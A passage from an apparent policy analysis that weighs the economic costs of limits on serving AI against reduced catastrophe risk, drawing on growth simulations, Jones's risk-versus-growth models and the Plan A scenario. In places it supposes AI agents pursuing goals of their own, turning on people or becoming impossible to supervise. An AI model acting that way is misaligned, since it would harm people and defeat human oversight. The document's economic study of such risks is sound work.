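Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World on average, and Sytsma describes its economy in 2045 as nearly four times as large. (Other passages give the ratio as 3.6 or three, and the results themselves as 3.55.) These two numbers don't seem to fit together. An economy growing at 5.8 percent for 20 years ends up only about 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2.0 percent:

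(1.058 ÷ 1.020)^20 ≈ 2.1

Both numbers can be right, because they are separate averages over very unequal runs. For example, if Agent World grew 2.6 points faster than Tool World in nine of ten runs and 14.6 points faster in the tenth, its average advantage would be 3.8 points and its median advantage 2.6, as in Sytsma's results. After 20 years, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World in each of the nine runs and 14.5 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio would be 2.9. Some of Sytsma's runs are far more extreme. A single run that ended with Agent World a thousand times as large would raise the average ratio over all 1,000 runs by about 1.

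The median is a better guide to the typical run. At the median, agents would make the economy about two-thirds larger by 2045, which is still an enormous gain. The "nearly four times larger" figure mostly reflects a small number of runs with explosive growth. In about 2 percent of runs, when agents are few and not very productive, Agent World does slightly worse than Tool World.

All of these gains depend on Agent World's assumption that developers have solved alignment, so agents never cause serious harm, pursue goals of their own or have to be shut down. Agent World also leaves out unemployment, political resistance and explicit limits on energy, and treats agents as perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits. If alignment failed, a limit on agents might sacrifice none of this growth, because the growth would not have happened even without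 the limit.

Sytsma also calculates that the safety or other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for its slower growth, with future output discounted at 8 percent a year. The lower figure is for a very cautious government, which gives most weight to the runs where agents add little. Extending the difference in growth beyond 2045 raises the range to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

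### Which limit would keep the economy in Tool World?

The RAND comparison is not between a serving limit and a training-only cap. Tool World has no ceiling on compute but lacks agents that can replace people, an absence that either kind of limit might bring about. A training cap could prevent developers from ever building such agents, while a serving limit would let them exist but restrict their number.

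If a training cap had already kept the economy in Tool World, a serving limit could reduce GDP by much less. In Sytsma's results, AI tools add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which makes the economy 3 percent larger by 2045 than it would be without AI. A serving limit that eliminated all AI use could therefore cost at most 3 percent of GDP. That figure is probably too low, because Sytsma's tools improve only research and don't directly help the programmers, doctors or accountants who use them.

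But suppose models within the training cap could already work as agents, perhaps with a lot of compute on each task. A serving limit would then reduce the number of agents, and its cost could approach the difference between the two worlds. Across Sytsma's runs, growth was about 0.03 percentage points faster for each 1 percent increase in the number of AI agents. Taken literally, this implies that halving their number would lower annual growth by about 2 percentage points. The runs also differed in other ways, so the number of agents may not explain all of the difference in growth.

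The benefits also depend heavily on agents' share of all researchers. Where agents made up less than a quarter, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. The largest gains came when they made up more than nine-tenths. So a ceiling low enough to keep agents a minority among researchers might slow growth nearly as much as banning them, while a moderate reduction in an economy that already had few agents would slow it only a little. This pattern depends on Sytsma's assumption about how research becomes harder as knowledge accumulates, an effect nobody has measured for AI researchers.

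Many advocates want a delay instead of a permanent ban. Sytsma estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by a year is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP in the median run, or roughly 5 percent for each month. A serving limit that delayed the takeoff by a year would cost less than that, because the calculation moves the economy's entire path by a year, including the growth that would have happened without AI. The same calculation for an economy that grows at a steady 2 percent, with no takeoff, gives about 20 percent of GDP, so only about two-thirds of the 60 percent can be the result of AI.

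### How much growth is at stake?

Other economists expect a gain closer to Sytsma's median than to the average. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. They stress that this is not a forecast. At the high end of the range, growth in Epoch AI's *GATE* model is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent while AI is automating the economy.

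Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be in a given year before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, while one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows 16.6 percent a year. If growth without AI were 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 35 percent larger after 15 years. A limit that eliminated all of AI's contribution would therefore leave people about a third poorer than if the economy had doubled, though still richer than they are now.

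Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require several conditions to hold at once, and they doubt that all of them will. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, including research. People would have to keep spending most of their money on what AI produces rather than on things that still need human contact or scarce physical materials. Companies would need buyers for the extra output, and AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to destroy little of its value.

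If Moll and Imas are right, a serving limit would cost less than the more dramatic forecasts imply, because another million chips add little to output where land, materials or human attention limit growth. A serving limit would cost the most if AI automated nearly everything, including research, which is also the outcome its advocates fear most. An estimate that excludes explosive growth from the benefits of a cap should therefore exclude it from the costs too.

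### Investment at risk

Some of the largest figures in this debate measure the cost of building data centers, not the value of the work they do. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American investment in AI data centers and their power supply will total about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than any of the country's canal, railroad, highway or telecommunications booms. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $41 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.

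A serving limit would cost society the difference between the value of the lost AI services and the value of whatever people built instead. This is not the same as the $10.3 trillion, most of which companies have not yet spent. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested a little over $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, including projects unrelated to AI. If a ceiling stopped companies from building more, they would keep the unspent money and could invest it in something else.

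Money already spent on data centers is easy to count twice. A data center is valuable because of the services it will provide, so an estimate of lost use already includes most of the loss from leaving it idle. That spending also covers buildings for research and training, so a training-only cap would put part of it at risk too.

Construction also creates demand for workers and materials. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Furman assumes that American companies import 75 percent of the extra equipment and materials, and imports add nothing to American GDP. Rising stock prices during the boom also encouraged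 people to spend more, which brought the total effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent.

These figures are much smaller than some in public debate. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or nearly 40 percent of the total. In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That is a smaller loss than the recession that the St. Louis Fed estimate can seem to imply would follow a limit on AI.

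A serving limit that stopped construction would temporarily impose some or all of this cost. The American economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, so the boom has pushed up interest rates and discouraged other investment, such as housing. Some of that investment would return if the boom ended. Furman's estimate also excludes any productivity gains from AI, which would be the main loss under a long-lasting limit. It measures the economic harm from a sudden stop, while the estimates by Sytsma and by Moll and Imas measure the benefits people would miss over the following decades.

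A sudden stop could do more damage if it led to a financial crisis. In 2026, the five companies' investment is likely to exceed the cash their businesses generate, for the first time, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements hide some of the debt, and that repayment depends on a few large tenants and on uncertain demand for AI. A ceiling at present use would leave finished data centers full and might raise their rents, so lenders to unfinished ones would bear most of the losses. A ceiling below present use would also empty some finished data centers, whose owners would still have to repay their loans.

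## How advocates and critics weigh risk against cost

People who agree on what a serving limit would cost can still disagree about whether to adopt one. Some expect it to prevent a catastrophe, others expect it to prevent very little, and they value the lives and income at stake differently. Economists have standard ways to compare small risks of death with lost income, and a few have applied them to AI.

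### The break-even formula

A limit is worth its cost if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × value at stake > cost.

Dividing the cost by the value at stake gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in probability that would justify the cost.

Suppose a limit costs 1 percent of the world's yearly output of about $120 trillion, or $1.2 trillion a year. Suppose also that the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill all 8.2 billion people, and that governments value each life at $1 million, for a total of $8,200 trillion. The limit then breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.015 percentage points for each year it lasts. At $10 million a life, the break-even reduction is about 0.0015 points. Counting people not yet born would lower it further, while a catastrophe that killed only some people would raise it.

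Almost any limit looks cheap on these numbers, but so does almost any other policy that might prevent extinction. Nobody can measure the risk from AI to within 0.015 points. One well-informed person could put the effect of a serving limit at one point and another could put it at zero, and they couldn't use the formula to settle the disagreement.

A serving cap added to a training cap can remove only the risk that the training cap leaves. If that remaining risk is 0.1 percent a year, removing all of it would be worth about $8 trillion a year, or 7 percent of world output. A serving cap that costs $1.2 trillion a year would then have to remove at least 15 percent of the remaining risk to justify its cost. The table gives this share for other costs and risk levels.

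| Yearly cost of the serving cap | 1% yearly risk left | 0.1% yearly risk left | 0.01% yearly risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of world output | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 1% of world output | 1.5% | 15% | Can't break even |
| 5% of world output | 7% | 73% | Can't break even |

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, halving the use of AI under a training cap lowers productivity by about 2.4 percent. If that were the cost worldwide, the serving cap would have to remove 35 percent of a 0.1 percent risk to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks models within the training cap are harmless will put the remaining risk near zero and reject nearly any serving cap, while someone who thinks existing models could already automate AI research will put the risk much higher. A cap on customers' use could even raise the risk if a developer gave the freed chips to its researchers, in which case the cap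 would not be worth any cost.

### Growth against survival

So far the cost has been money lost in a single year. But if a limit slows economic growth, people are poorer in every later year too. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares growth with survival directly. In his first model, a society uses advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. The society should continue until

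v(c) = g ÷ δ, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c).

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) is the well-being it brings, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar, so v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts average yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, g ÷ δ is 10, and the society should use AI until people are rich enough for v, the value of life, to reach 10. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5. Since v is already higher than that, the society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the model, but most people's uncertainty about AI easily spans both.

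How long the society should continue also depends on how quickly extra money stops mattering. Jones uses the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ),

with a logarithm in place of the second term when γ is 1. The constant ū makes life worth living at today's consumption. The number γ measures risk aversion. At a γ of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without end. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling, and no amount of money can push it higher. The table assumes 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk.

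| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Poorer people would accept more risk for the same growth. With a γ of 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American and 13 for someone who consumes twice as much. The poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, while the richer person would accept less than 0.8 percent.

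Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. It also allows for AI that cures diseases, which he models as a drop in the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The figures below are the highest extinction risks worth taking in this model.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
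| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7 percent. Longer lives justify a far higher risk, because avoiding death from cancer benefits a person as much as avoiding death in a catastrophe. This second result depends on Jones's moral assumption that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people disagree.

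Both models offer a choice between using AI and not using it, but the same reasoning covers a partial limit. For small changes, a limit that lowers yearly growth by Δg and yearly extinction risk by Δδ is worthwhile if

Δδ > Δg ÷ v.

With v at 6, a cap that lowers growth by one percentage point must reduce risk by about 0.17 points to break even, 11 times the earlier figure. In the RAND study, the median gap in annual growth between an economy with AI agents and one with only AI tools was 2.6 points. A serving cap that eliminated all of that extra growth would have to lower the yearly risk by more than 0.4 points, which is impossible if only 0.1 points remain after the training cap. A cap that reduced growth by 0.1 points would need to remove about 0.017 points of risk, or a sixth of what remains.

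### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

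In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × L.

One way to estimate how much to spend on reducing extinction risk is to multiply three numbers: the risk itself, the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for the second number, the estimate is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

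For more exact results, Jones needs to know how the risk responds to spending. He assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, x is the amount spent, φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove and α is how well the money works. In the baseline case, people face a single 1 percent risk at the end of ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent.

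| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one present population | 29.5% |

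Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third.

Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar does enough good, which in this model means roughly that

ξ × T × W > 1.

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to eliminate that risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the original risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing.

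A serving cap fits this model if the output people give up counts as spending. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about 1 percent over a decade, which is Jones's baseline. If a serving cap could remove at most a fifth of that risk, the fourth row would justify giving up 5.9 percent of GDP, provided the cap reduced risk as much per dollar as the spending Jones imagines. If the training cap left a risk of 0.1 percent for the whole decade, it would be right to give up nothing. Experts disagree by more than the difference between those two cases. Unlike a budget, a real cap would also cost very little at first because it would mostly end low-value uses, but ending those might do nothing for safety.

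Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even higher figure than Jones's average. They assume moderate risk aversion (1.5), a discount rate of 3 percent a year and AI that raises growth to 30 percent. Even at the lowest estimates of catastrophe among AI experts, around 1 percent, they find that society should be willing to permanently give up at least 10 percent of its consumption in exchange for a future in which abundance is certain. A serving cap can't offer that certainty, so it would be worth less.

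### The argument from a 10 percent risk

MIRI's case for its draft agreement contains no cost-benefit calculation. Scher and colleagues argue that a government need not expect extinction, as MIRI does, to want a halt, because even a 10 percent chance is unacceptable. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, gave a figure of 20 percent that year. Governments impose strict safety rules in nuclear power and other industries against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

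By the break-even formula, removing a 10 percent risk of extinction would be worth $820 trillion, nearly seven years of world output. That is a powerful argument for doing something, but it doesn't show that any particular measure would work, and Scher and colleagues don't estimate how far their agreement would reduce the risk. They list its disadvantages without estimating their dollar cost: people would go without better AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and some governments might abuse their new powers.

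Advocates of serving limits also cannot credit those limits with removing the whole 10 percent risk. If a training cap and a ban on dangerous research had already cut the risk to 1 percent, a serving cap could remove at most one percentage point, and crediting it with ten would count the other nine twice. No advocate appears to have estimated how much further a serving cap would reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues describe the conditions that would make one necessary, but do not estimate how likely those conditions are or how great the danger would be if they held.

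### Plan A in numbers

*AI 2040: Plan A* gives more numbers for a slowdown than any other proposal. AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation and its consequences as predictions. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI companies publish all their research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Meanwhile, governments limit how fast the stocks of AI chips and robots can grow, and companies trade permits to own them.

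In the scenario, that limit allows production of chips and robots to grow fourfold a year, but Rodriguez and Cox report a cap of one doubling a year. The two figures probably apply to different periods, since compute in Davidson's account of Plan A grows much faster before 2033 than after it.

Either way, this limit is very loose. The American share in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, which is about 250 times the number of H100-equivalents the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. At 30 agents per chip, American chips alone could run 150 billion agents. Even so, demand is strong enough that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

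Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* puts the scenario's economic growth at 50 percent in 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox put it at about 85 percent for 2032–33. Growth then stays above 80 percent a year until 2039. In AI Futures Project's economic model, world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which pays each American $45,000 in 2032. According to the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, the dividend later reaches $1 million a year, and $10 million by 2040.

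The early dividend is consistent with the permit price. Selling all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to each of 340 million Americans would cost $15.3 trillion. It is unclear whether a government could sell that many permits every year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Rodriguez that he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers it because he considers the alternatives worse. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

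If Plan A cut the risk of extinction from 50 percent to 15 percent, it would be worth about $2,900 trillion by the break-even formula, or 24 years of present world output. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verifying it would cost less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center. But that 35-point reduction would come from the whole package, which also includes the pause at human-expert level, open research, safety work and the power to destroy chips if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo doesn't say how much of it would come from the growth limit. Davidson's argument about accumulating chips implies that a limit this loose could make a later collapse of the deal more dangerous.

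Plan A reaches growth of 80 percent a year by letting companies deploy human-level AI on billions of chips, so that growth is not evidence that limits on serving would cost little. A training cap as strict as MIRI's is meant to prevent such AI from existing, and a fixed serving cap would rule out running it on that many chips.

### Disputes over Plan A's economics

Some critics share Plan A's aims but doubt its numbers. With somewhat weaker restrictions, which may be the most governments would accept, growth of 30 to 60 percent a year seems more plausible than 80 percent. A robot permit would probably also cost more than $200,000, since a robot that could replace several workers around the clock would quickly earn that back. In that case, the limit would slow the economy more than the scenario allows for.

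The robot limit may also be the hardest part to negotiate. Equal permits per person would shrink China's lead in robots, while permits based on existing stocks would lock it in. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a robot. In the United States, one party might demand a low limit to protect jobs and the other a high one to create wealth. Governments might do better to leave robots out of the first agreement and add them a year or two later. Yet even Plan A's date of 2032 could be too late for workers if large job losses began in 2031.

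*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes a more basic objection from Krier, a policy analyst, and rejects much of it. Krier doubts that AI will spread through the economy or produce explosive growth as quickly as Plan A assumes. He also thinks Plan A is wrong to assume that AI companies will capture nearly all the profits, and that those profits will survive when governments take a large share and force companies to publish their methods. If Krier is right about growth, the limit would cost less than Plan A implies, because there would be less growth to lose, but there would also be less income for the dividend.

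Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about what to limit. Plan A lets the number of chips grow and tries to hold back better algorithms. Some supporters would rather restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, partly because a government can count chips more easily than it can police ideas. One guess is that this would gain 15 to 30 years. It would work much more like a strict serving cap than Plan A does, and would give up most of the growth that pays for Plan A's dividend.

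A third choice is to stop almost completely. Plan A takes that option seriously but expects an agreement to do so to collapse within about a decade, partly because secret projects would keep advancing while others were halted. Payments of $45,000 a year would also give voters a reason to support Plan A that a complete halt couldn't offer.

### People who die while waiting

Delay could lead to lost lives as well as lost income, because people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett are among the critics who count the lives and output lost to delay.

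If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, as Jones assumes, each year of delay leads to the deaths of 0.5 percent of the population, or 41 million people. To save as many lives as are lost, the delay has to lower the probability of extinction by half a percentage point for each year it lasts, more than 30 times the figure based on income alone. Eliminating a 10 percent risk would then justify a delay of at most 20 years. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

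The break-even figure depends heavily on how much longer the people who die would otherwise have lived. If new treatments would have given each of them ten more years, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the figure falls to an eighth of a point a year. If AI could make lives extremely long, the years lost per person would be much closer in the two cases. The calculation also assumes that AI halves deaths immediately, though new treatments have to go through trials. It leaves out people not yet born, who would lose little from a ten-year delay but would never live if humanity died out.

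A serving cap has smaller benefits and harms when it is added to a training cap. The training cap would already have delayed any cures that need better models. If permitted models could still reduce deaths by a tenth, and the serving cap prevented all of that reduction, 8.2 million more people would die each year. That equals the expected number of lives the serving cap could save by eliminating a 0.1 percent extinction risk. Exempting medical research would avoid much of this loss, but someone would have to check that the exempt chips were being used for medical research.

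### How long the limit lasts, and how much the future counts

To be worthwhile, a cap that costs 1 percent of output for ten years has to lower the probability of catastrophe by a total of 0.15 percentage points. That reduction is still small, but it has to last after the cap ends, because otherwise the cap has only postponed the danger.

Postponing a catastrophe is worth far less than preventing one. If an average life worth $1 million has 40 years left, each year of it is worth $25,000. Delaying a 10 percent risk of extinction by a year is then worth about $20 trillion across the world's population, compared with $820 trillion for removing it. In the other 90 percent of cases, the delay would also postpone AI's benefits by a year. The argument for a temporary cap therefore depends on whether people use the time to reduce the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension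 for EAs*, a follow-up to Jones's first paper, considers pauses before AI is deployed. After its calculations were corrected in August 2025, pausing was the best choice under some assumptions.

Discounting gives future gains less weight than present ones, so it matters when a cap costs money now to prevent a disaster much later. For a catastrophe 20 years away, the break-even figure of 0.015 points rises to 0.018 at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, 0.026 at 3 percent and 0.068 at 8 percent, the rate in the RAND study.

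Giving the future more weight can favor either caution or risk-taking. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with a γ of 2, it lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on health. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation lives longer too. The second result depends on the assumption that people must take the gamble on AI now or never. A society that waited until AI was safer could have the longer lives without most of the risk. Jones says it may be best to delay while safety research is still reducing the danger.

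### Countries that stay out

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that bound only those two countries might last a couple of years. They want the agreement to cover the whole world because a catastrophe that began anywhere could reach everyone.

Low membership is less of a problem for a serving cap than companies moving their work to countries without one. If countries with half the world's output and half the dangerous activity adopt a cap, its cost and benefit are both about half those of a global cap, so whether it is worthwhile may not change. But if companies in those countries rent chips elsewhere, the members lose income while the risk stays the same. The risk could even grow if the work moved somewhere with weaker safeguards.

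Small countries also have little reason to adopt a cap alone. For a country with 2 percent of the world's people, output and AI, a cap that costs 1 percent of GDP would cost $24 billion a year. If the cap eliminates the country's share of a 0.1 percent world risk, the benefit is $164 billion for humanity but only about $3 billion for the country's own citizens. The country would therefore lose by acting alone, even though it would gain if every country adopted the cap.

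The United States differs because it has so much of the world's AI and values its citizens' lives so highly. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3,400 trillion in total. An American cap that lowered the world's yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points would be worth $1.7 trillion to Americans alone, nearly six times its cost of 1 percent of GDP. That would hold only if the work didn't move abroad and no rival used the cap to get ahead.

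### When to lift a cap

Keeping a cap after the danger has passed wastes money, but lifting it too early may mean it achieved only a delay. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their cap. Alignment research should have a years-long record of solving problems, and experts should agree that its methods will work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to build the next systems. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

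These conditions are hard to judge, and companies that want to expand would have a strong incentive to argue that they had met them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment dealt with this problem. None of them set out conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

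A fixed end date for the limit is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last years preparing to expand as soon as it passed. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not let outsiders decide a matter of national security. Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period while a new organization worked out the conditions for continuing AI development safely. The limit would then rise in steps.

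Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data center, so that members could respond if an outsider began building one. About 70 percent of treaties in a sample of 86 required longer notice.

Finke is discussing a limit on training. A serving cap would need different tests for when to raise it, because better alignment of future models doesn't show that people can supervise the agents already running. Governments could raise the cap when inspectors can reliably detect dangerous use, or when employers can automate more without a jump in unemployment. They could also raise it a little at a time and watch the effects, which is much riskier with a training limit because a single run could produce a model that nobody can control.
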